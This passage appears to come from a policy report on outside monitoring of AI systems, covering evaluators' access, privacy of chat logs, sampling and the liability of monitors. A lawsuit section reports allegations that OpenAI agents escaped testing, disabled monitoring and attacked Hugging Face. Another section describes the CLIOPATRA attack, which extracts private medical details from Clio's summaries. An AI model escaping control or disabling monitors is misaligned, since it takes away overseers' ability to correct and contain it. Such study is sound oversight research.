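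Developers can also point to two real leaks that Hurel and colleagues cite. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2025, thieves stole credentials belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to take large amounts of data. Only the LLaMA leak involved outsiders who had received a model to study, and Meta had given them the weights, which none of the four methods requires. Simple precautions, such as credentials that expire automatically, would reduce the risk of a theft like the Drift one.

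The evidence that companies use secrecy as an excuse is mostly indirect. Four competing developers let METR read their models' hidden reasoning in early 2026, so commercial secrecy does not rule out that kind of access. OpenAI's earlier contracts made even their own terms confidential, although knowing those terms would hardly help a rival build a better model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time as well as limited access and information. Trade secrets explain the limited access better than the lack of time.

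A developer that refuses a request should therefore have to explain what a rival could do with the information and why none of these methods would protect it. If the two sides still disagreed, an authority could examine the material and decide, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case. In the wrong-order example, a query system could count how often the model chose an order number that was not in the customer's details. To learn why the model then reported success, an evaluator might have to read the training tasks in a secure room, under a duty of confidence. Neither check would require taking a copy of the weights.

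## Whose conversations would an outside monitor read?

Secure rooms and query systems can protect a developer's secrets, but customers wrote much of what an inspector would want to study there. To find out why the assistant cancelled the wrong order, a person or program has to read what the customer typed. She may have told the bank, but not a regulator or a university, that she had just lost her job, or that the coat was for her mother, who has since died. The log may also contain the stranger's name and address, even though he never used the assistant.

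### Why deleting names is not enough

Software can remove most names, phone numbers and account numbers from a conversation, but identifying details in a story are much harder to remove. Suppose a customer writes that she is the only vet on a small island and that her husband starts chemotherapy on Thursday. Anyone who lives there could identify her and would learn that her husband is ill. Longer conversations usually contain more of these clues. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says that ChatGPT logs often exceed 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords.

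In August 2006, the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Two *New York Times* reporters soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches about her town and people who shared her surname. That took the reporters some effort, but language models have made such guesses easy. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 infer details such as home town, age and income from people's Reddit comments, and its first guess was right up to 85% of the time.

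Some information is private even if nobody can tell whose it is. For example, a company's unreleased source code is still secret after software has removed the programmer's name.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The best-documented dispute over access to AI conversations is about copyright, not safety. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train models, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers also say ChatGPT repeats their articles to users, and they wanted users' conversations as evidence.

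In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that this included chats users had chosen to delete. The duty to save new logs ended more than four months later, on 26 September, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). Until then, users could not count on a deleted chat being erased. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

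The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. These came from consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024, and business and API customers were not affected, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI began removing identifying details from the sample, but in October 2025 it refused to hand over the full sample.

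In its December 2025 objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that its software removed names and contact details but was not designed to remove other private information, such as medical or financial details. It offered instead to search the sample for text that matched the publishers' articles, hand over only the conversations that contained it, and describe the rest with automatic labels. It interpreted the publishers' own estimates to mean that only one to six conversations in 100,000 had any specific connection to their work. OpenAI also pointed out that the *Times* had so far successfully resisted, on similar grounds, handing over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models.

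The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument a pretext. They said that anonymisation and the court's protective order, which limits who may see the evidence, already dealt with the problem. They also denied conceding that the other conversations were irrelevant. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that under OpenAI's offer, one side would control the search and the other could not check that it had found everything. An outside monitor would have the same problem if it let a company search its own logs.

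Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and on 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision. He accepted that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order did enough to protect users' privacy. Conversations that copied no articles could still be relevant, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on ChatGPT's many other uses. OpenAI had cited a case in which an appeals court protected secretly wiretapped calls, but Stein found that ChatGPT's users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had voluntarily shared their words with OpenAI.

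OpenAI had by then supplied a version with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it with fewer redactions, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). The new version arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles. Redaction can therefore remove words that an investigator needs and still leave a person, such as a vet, recognisable.

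In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of the conversations they had chosen for the sample. They also say OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs when it already had tools to do so, and that by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million conversations without identifying details. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Wang had already ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

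OpenAI was still relying on the sample in October, when it told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Both sides had asked for a ruling without a trial and were still waiting for one in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The main question, whether training on the articles was lawful, remained open going into December 2026.

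### What European law asks of a monitor

Under the GDPR, anyone who handles identifiable conversations needs a legal basis. A bank that checks its own assistant can often rely on "legitimate interests". It must have a genuine reason, need the data for that purpose, and show that its customers' interests do not outweigh its own. The need requirement could rule out reading a million chats if a program could count the mismatched order numbers instead. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a supervisor needs a law that gives it the job. A developer can rely on a legal obligation if European or national law requires it to hand over records, but a request from an American regulator would not qualify.

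The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids its use unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims and laws that serve a substantial public interest, but not legitimate interests. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that if a company collects a mixed set of data in bulk without separating it, the ban covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. Any large random sample of chats will include information about someone's health. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but neither it nor the GDPR has a general exception for AI safety monitoring.

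A monitor's duties also depend on whether it is a controller, as the bank is, or only a processor. A firm that the bank hires to count wrong cancellations is a processor if it follows the bank's instructions. If the firm used the conversations to improve its own products, it would become a controller for that use. A university group that chooses its own research question is a controller, so it needs its own legal basis and normally has to tell people that it has their data, unless that would take disproportionate effort.

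Removing names can sometimes take a monitor outside these rules. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone from it. The ruling could help a monitor that receives only error counts or scrambled account codes, but it would help much less with full conversations, because the vet's own words could identify her.

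### Who counts as a listener in American law?

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that carry or store electronic messages for the public from knowingly disclosing the content of those messages. A company may disclose a message if the sender or recipient consents, or if it needs to protect its own rights or property. It may also disclose messages to the government in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The Act has no exception for researchers or safety evaluators, and courts have held that a subpoena in a private lawsuit does not override it. Companies may share records that don't include content, such as when a message was sent, more freely with private organisations than with the government.

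Congress wrote the Act for messages between people, and lawyers disagree about how it applies to chatbots. If OpenAI counts as the recipient of what a user types, it may be able to consent to disclosure by itself. If it instead counts as a computing service that processes the user's data for her, the Act protects that data only if OpenAI may not access the content for other purposes, and many chatbots' terms allow training on it. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used customers' content for their own business, though the state's Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. OpenAI's December 2025 objection did not rely on the Act, so Stein's ruling does not settle how the Act applies to chatbots.

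The bank can probably consent to disclosure both as the recipient of its customers' messages and as the cloud company's customer. In the US, an outside monitor will therefore usually find it easier to get conversations through a deployer such as the bank than through the host or developer.

A live feed also raises a wiretapping problem. Federal law generally allows someone to intercept a conversation if one participant agrees, so the bank's agreement would normally be enough. California requires everyone's agreement. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies including Verizon and Hulu sued Google over its customer-service AI. The AI listened to calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the staff. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies. The judge let the case go ahead because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving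 its models, whether or not it had done so.

Other Californian judges have asked whether the vendor actually used the recordings, and *Ambriz* was an early ruling that did not find that Google had broken the law. But the state's wiretap law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so a monitor that listened to 100,000 conversations could in theory owe $500 million. The monitor would be safer if its contract and software both prevented it from using the conversations for anything except the agreed checks.

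A developer's own review of chats can also draw complaints. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action claiming that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### What can the customer agree to?

Consent solves some of these problems. If the bank clearly tells the customer, before she types anything, that a named firm checks conversations for mistakes, and she agrees, the bank has a good defence against a Californian wiretap claim. In the EU, her consent must also be specific and freely given, and she can withdraw it later. A sentence deep in the bank's terms would not be enough, nor would making her agree or lose access to her account.

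A user who agrees to monitoring cannot consent for the other people in her conversations, such as a husband whose chemotherapy she describes or a stranger she mentions. A worker who uses a company chatbot may also feel unable to refuse, which is why European regulators seldom accept employees' consent as freely given.

Relying on consent would also distort the results. Fraudsters would decline, so the monitor would see only an unusually honest group of users. Monitoring for crime or dangerous misuse therefore needs a basis other than consent, usually a law with its own limits.

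### How many conversations must someone read?

Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and a monitor reads n conversations chosen at random. The chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, so for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful conversation it needs

1 − (0.99999)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≈ 300,000

A sample of that size would contain three harmful conversations on average. Reading it would take 10,000 hours at two minutes per conversation, and nearly all the people whose words the monitor read would have done nothing wrong. The monitor would also have to recognise the harmful conversations. Measuring how often they occur takes far more reading than finding one example. The monitor would need around 100 harmful conversations to estimate the rate to within about 20%, so it would have to read about 10 million in total.

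In the copyright case, the number of relevant conversations depends heavily on what counts as relevant. A rate of one to six in 100,000 would mean between 200 and 1,200 in the sample of 20 million. OpenAI's expert counted only word-for-word copies and reported 24, or about one in 830,000. At that rate, a monitor would have to read 2.5 million randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such copy.

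Targeted sampling reduces how much a monitor has to read by starting with conversations that look suspicious. For example, if a classifier flags 1% of all conversations, and these include 80% of the harmful ones, a monitor could find most of the harmful conversations by reading only the flagged ones.

| Where the monitor looks | How common harm is there | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of including one |
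|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| The 1% that the classifier flags | 1 in 1,250 | 3,750 |
| The 99% that it does not flag | 1 in 495,000 | 1.5 million |

The targeted search needs one-eightieth of the reading and exposes far fewer people. But it cannot find the fifth of harmful conversations that the classifier misses, which are likely to be the new or unusual kinds. Checking for those would take five times as much reading as a random sample of everything. The monitor also cannot reliably estimate how common harm is from a targeted sample unless it knows how much the classifier misses. And if the classifier reacts to certain dialects or religious words, the monitor will read the conversations of people who use them more often.

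A sensible monitor would read mostly flagged conversations, add a smaller random sample, and report the two separately.

### Can a summary replace the conversations?

In December 2024, Anthropic published a different approach called Clio, a system that lets analysts study how people use its Claude models without reading their chats.

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts features such as its topic and language, leaving out identifying details.
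2. Software groups conversations with similar topics.
3. Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different users. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
4. Another model checks the descriptions for private information, and analysts see the groups and their totals.

When Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects it knew, Clio reconstructed the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. On real traffic, Clio revealed a network of accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. Their conversations broke the rules only when taken together, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A random sample of 300,000 chats could have included some of this spam without anyone noticing.

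Other developers also study conversations in bulk. For a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI de-identified a million messages and had software classify them, so that nobody on the research team saw the text. Google researchers proposed *Urania* (2025), which resembles Clio but adds differential privacy, a technique that puts random noise into the grouping and the totals so that adding or removing one conversation can change the published result only by a small, provable amount. This makes the results less detailed, especially about rare topics. Anthropic has also summarised individual sessions in which agents used computers, then summarised those summaries to find misuse, such as click fraud, that is visible only across many sessions.

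Clio's protections come with no such proof. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants specially written chats so that Clio groups them with a target's conversation and reveals part of that conversation in its summary of the group. In tests on invented medical chats, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom extracted the target's medical history 39% of the time. A regulator that published such summaries would need a stronger guarantee than a model classifying them as safe.

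Totals are also of little use to someone investigating a single incident. Clio might show that 4% of the assistant's conversations were about cancelling orders, but not that one of them had wrongly cancelled order 58214. It would drop a group that contained only that mistake. Even many wrong cancellations could be grouped with ordinary refund conversations if nobody had told the model to compare order numbers. The investigator needs the time, the model version and the exact tool call, which summaries are designed to leave out. An outsider also has to trust the company to run the system on all its conversations, though protected hardware could help to check that.

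### When a safety channel becomes a surveillance channel

Once a company has built a way for outsiders to read conversations, other people will want to use it. A system that searches for bomb-making instructions can search just as easily for people who ask about abortion or criticise the government. The purpose of a record can change quickly. In the copyright case, messages that people wrote to get help with their work or their marriages became evidence in a dispute about newspaper articles.

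Monitoring may also discourage people from asking about sensitive subjects. Jonathon Penney found in a 2016 study that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies in June 2013. If chatbot users reacted the same way, some would avoid asking about their own drug use or suicidal thoughts. People planning a crime could switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, so the most dangerous users might be the first to escape monitoring.

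Developers already store users' conversations, and some have people or classifiers review them, so refusing all outside access would not make those conversations private. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that if OpenAI really cared about privacy, it would not collect so much data. Only some business customers avoid this storage, through zero-retention contracts.

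The danger depends heavily on what information passes through the channel. A searchable copy of every chat would be very useful to the police, who could do almost nothing with a count of mismatched order numbers. A law could require authorities to give reasons before they open a conversation, and require monitors to produce counts and summaries by default. It could also forbid other uses of what the monitor finds, except in an emergency, and require a record of every conversation a person opens so that a court could check for abuse. Such rules can be repealed, so collecting little is safer than collecting everything and relying on rules against reading it.

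In the coat example, the stranger has a good reason to want someone to read the customer's conversation, but the customer has done nothing to lose her privacy. An investigator could settle most of his complaint by comparing two order numbers in the log, the one in her account details and the one in the tool call, without reading what she said about her mother.

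## Who pays when an outside monitor is wrong?

An investigator who compares those two order numbers could still overlook the mismatch, blame the bank for the shop's error, or leave a copy of the log on a train.

| Mistake | Example | Who is harmed | Whom they might sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | An evaluator approves a model that controls an insulin pump, and it gives a patient too much | The patient | The pump's manufacturer, and perhaps the evaluator |
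| False alarm | A host suspends the bank's assistant over harmless requests | The bank and its customers | The bank could sue the host; customers would have to turn to the bank |
| Leak | A thief steals an evaluator's laptop with training plans and customers' chats on it | The developer and the customers | The evaluator, and whoever gave it the data |

The stranger who lost his coat had a contract with the shop, so he doesn't need any of these claims. The shop owes him the coat or his money back, and can then try to recover its loss from the bank.

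### When a monitor misses a danger

Evaluators work for developers or deployers, but the people they fail to protect usually have no contract with them. American courts often turn to section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of case law that many states follow. It covers anyone who provides a service to a client that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. The third person can sue a careless provider for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk, the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed the third person, or somebody relied on the service.

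The rule applies to unpaid work too. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), an insurer had inspected a building site for free and missed dangers in a hoist, which fell and killed several workers. The Supreme Court of Illinois held the insurer liable. METR and Transluce therefore can't avoid the rule by refusing payment.

In the insulin pump example, the patient's best argument would be reliance. If the manufacturer skipped some of its own tests because an evaluator had approved the model, the evaluator's carelessness contributed to the injury. The other two situations fit less well, because an evaluator who overlooks an existing fault has not made it worse, and one who only gives advice has not taken over the manufacturer's duties. The agreed scope also matters. The three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face answered seven questions and listed what they had left out, so it would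 be hard to argue that they had undertaken to prevent another attack.

Section 324A does not cover people who have only lost money. For them, the leading case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. They had supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet for the importer to show to lenders. One of those lenders, Ultramares, lost its money. New York's highest court refused to let it sue for ordinary negligence, because accountants would then face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a claim for fraud, and said that severe carelessness could be evidence of fraud.

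Courts have since relaxed the rule a little. In California, where many AI developers are based, *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) lets people sue over an auditor's careless misstatement if the auditor intended to influence them in a particular transaction. A bank that chose a model after reading an evaluator's public report would probably have no claim, but it might have one if the evaluator had written the report for it and other banks deciding whether to buy the model.

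### The certifier and the breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified that PIP met European safety rules. PIP went bankrupt and could not compensate the women who had received the implants, so they sought compensation from TÜV instead, according to the Associated Press.

TÜV said that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. A French court found it liable in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women would have to repay their compensation (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018. In February 2021, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021),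 or about €39 million in total. Other French appeals courts ruled that same year, and TÜV describes the results as "very different" (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023).

German courts were also hard to predict. The country's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim in 2017 but sent a health insurer's similar claim back for a new hearing in 2020.

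The EU Court of Justice had ruled in that patient's case, *Schmitt*, that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products themselves, but must act if they see evidence that a product may break the rules. Such evidence existed at PIP, which had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it was selling, and TÜV's inspectors had said that they had checked its records of raw materials. The French court therefore held in 2018 that they should have investigated further (Jones Day (2019), *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*). In January and June 2024, the court held that a certifier could be liable if surprise inspections that it should have made could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

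An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by approving a developer's logs when the host's bill shows far more traffic. Under the reasoning in *Schmitt*, she might not have to ask for the bill, but if she said she had checked it, a court could expect her to notice the gap. Being deceived is not a complete defence. TÜV still had to pay in civil cases, even though the French courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud in the criminal case (Informa Pharma Intelligence, *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*, 2018).

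The women sued TÜV because PIP had no money. With AI, the developer is usually far richer than the evaluator, so a victim would normally sue the developer first. Evaluators are more likely to be sued when they assess small companies that could go bankrupt.

### When a monitor raises a false alarm

If a host wrongly suspended a bank's AI assistant, the bank would sue for breach of contract. It would often recover little under terms like Anthropic's, which allow suspension on reasonable suspicion and limit damages.

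Developers can also sue an evaluator for defamation if she publishes a false finding that damages their reputation. In the US, a company that counts as a public figure, as OpenAI probably would in a dispute about AI safety, has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The Supreme Court applied that test to a product review in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). A magazine had written that the sound from Bose's loudspeakers wandered "about the room", when the tester had heard it move along a wall. Bose lost because a badly chosen phrase did not prove that the magazine had lied. An evaluator who misreads a test result in good faith should therefore be fairly safe in the US. She would be at greater risk in England, where the publisher has to prove that the statement is true or establish another defence. However, a company can sue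 there only if the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, it serious financial loss.

A developer could also claim that the evaluator wrongfully interfered with its contracts, for instance by persuading forty banks to stop using the developer's model. American courts generally reject such claims if the evaluator gave the banks true information, or honest advice that the banks had asked for.

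American companies that block harmful software already have some immunity from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects those who supply tools for blocking material that they or their users consider objectionable. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court used it to dismiss a case against an antivirus company that had blocked another company's program. But in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court refused to protect a security company that had allegedly blocked a rival's product to harm competition. In 2023 it added that calling the rival's product "malicious" and a "threat" could be a statement of fact, and therefore grounds for a lawsuit. It is uncertain whether section 230 would protect a gateway that blocks an agent's tool call. The exception for blocking meant to harm competition would be worth copying in any law for AI monitors.

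Immunity and indemnity affect the victim of a false alarm differently. If the law gave the host immunity, the bank would bear its own loss. If the host had an indemnity, which is a promise by someone else to cover its liability, the bank could still sue the host, and whoever gave the indemnity would pay. A government that orders a host to suspend an agent could offer the host an indemnity, so that the host would obey quickly and an innocent customer wouldn't have to pay for the government's mistake.

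### When a monitor leaks what it saw

A developer could sue an evaluator that carelessly broke its promise of confidentiality, but the evaluator could not pay what a leading model's weights are worth. Keeping the weights off the evaluator's computers therefore protects the developer better than the threat of a lawsuit.

People whose conversations leak can claim compensation under the GDPR. If a developer and an evaluator are both responsible, each is liable for the whole amount, so a claimant can pursue whichever has money. California lets people claim roughly $100 to $800 each if a business's poor security exposes certain kinds of personal data, though the law doesn't cover non-profits such as Transluce.

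A court may order even a careful evaluator to disclose secrets, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that she and the developer agree in advance how to handle such orders.

### Is it safer for a developer not to look?

Developers have a legal reason to be wary of monitors even when the monitors are right. Negligence often depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and a written warning makes this much easier to prove. A company that ignores the warning may also have to pay punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the wrongdoer.

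Lawyers already use warnings in this way. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had ignored "internal and external safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Four non-profits suing five AI developers cite reports that several of the developers were investigating thousands of attacks and other losses of control (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

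California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example of this dilemma. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew were dangerous, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI could therefore be held liable for signs it missed as well as for risks it knew about.

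Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also cites OpenAI's own reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also pointed to the independent report on the attack as evidence of its openness, so an outside finding can help a developer's defence as well as the case against it.

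The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations named, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. By early December, no court had ruled on the allegations.

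A developer that refused to look could still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios on which to hear the weather forecast. Few other owners supplied radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

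B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an outside assessment costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It would save $5 million on average, so refusing it would be careless.

The formula is simpler than the evidence that would be needed to apply it. A developer can defeat the argument for an assessment by keeping P unknown, since a victim with no access to the developer's systems has trouble proving that a test would have found anything.

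### What changes in Europe on 9 December

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on product liability, makes it harder for manufacturers to benefit from not knowing about defects. It treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects even without negligence. It covers products that first reach the market or enter use after 8 December 2026. Member states must pass their own laws to apply it, and as of 4 December Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

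Suppose the patient with the insulin pump sues under these rules. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including any evaluator's report in its files. The court must protect trade secrets and demand only what is necessary. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume that the pump was defective. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

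The manufacturer may escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This standard is objective, so the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that it never ran a test that others knew how to run. It also can't pay the patient less because an evaluator missed the defect too.

The directive does not list evaluators among those who are liable, so victims would have to sue them under national negligence law. A company that sells monitoring software could be liable under the directive, because the software is itself a product. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, so a gateway sold to stop dangerous doses could be defective if it let one through.

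The directive compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Hugging Face, as a company, could not claim under it, and neither could someone whose agent only wasted money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new law, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

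### Four ways to share the risk

| Remedy | What it does | Who bears the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for sharing | Stops courts from using a shared finding against the company that shared it | The victim, if she has no other proof | A company could share a finding in order to bury it |
| Capped liability | Limits what an evaluator can owe | The evaluator up to the cap, then the victim | A low cap makes carelessness cheap |
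| Insurance | Pays claims in return for a premium | The insurer | The policy may exclude AI |
| Liability for carelessness | Makes evaluators pay if they fall below a professional standard | The careless evaluator | Few evaluators could pay a large claim |

A safe harbour could be modelled on air accident investigations. Parties to American lawsuits for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. An AI law could similarly keep an evaluator's conclusions out of evidence while leaving the developer's logs available to victims.

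Germany caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence, but sets no cap for gross negligence. A cap based on the fees paid, like the one in Anthropic's terms, would limit METR's liability to zero when it works for free.

Insurance is becoming harder to rely on. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability policies, the kind an evaluator would buy. An evaluator could therefore buy a policy that excludes her main risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from leading developers.

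### Would immunity help or hurt?

The case for immunity is that one lawsuit could ruin an evaluator, even if the evaluator won. Without immunity, the few qualified organisations might avoid the riskiest models, or write reports with too many caveats to be usable. Illinois and many other states chose to protect workplace insurers after decisions like *Nelson*, partly because insurers might otherwise have stopped inspecting.

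Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong. The companies whose securities they rated paid their fees. American rules also long exempted the agencies from a form of liability that applied to other experts named in investor documents. Moody's gave its highest rating to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The payment system and bad models probably mattered more than the exemption, but the agencies had little to fear from being careless.

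Congress repealed the exemption in 2010. The agencies, suddenly exposed to liability, refused to let issuers use their ratings in those documents. Sales of some new securities stopped because the documents legally had to include a rating. Within days the securities regulator agreed not to enforce that requirement.

Legal protection for AI evaluators should depend on how carefully they work. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours only for auditors who follow established good practice, with an official body that checks auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This would protect an evaluator who missed a well-hidden fault, but not one who falsely claimed to have checked records. Evaluators' new standards, such as AEF-1, could help courts tell these cases apart. Until evaluators can buy reliable insurance, developers could pay into a shared fund for victims, so that compensation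 would not depend on what a small non-profit could afford.
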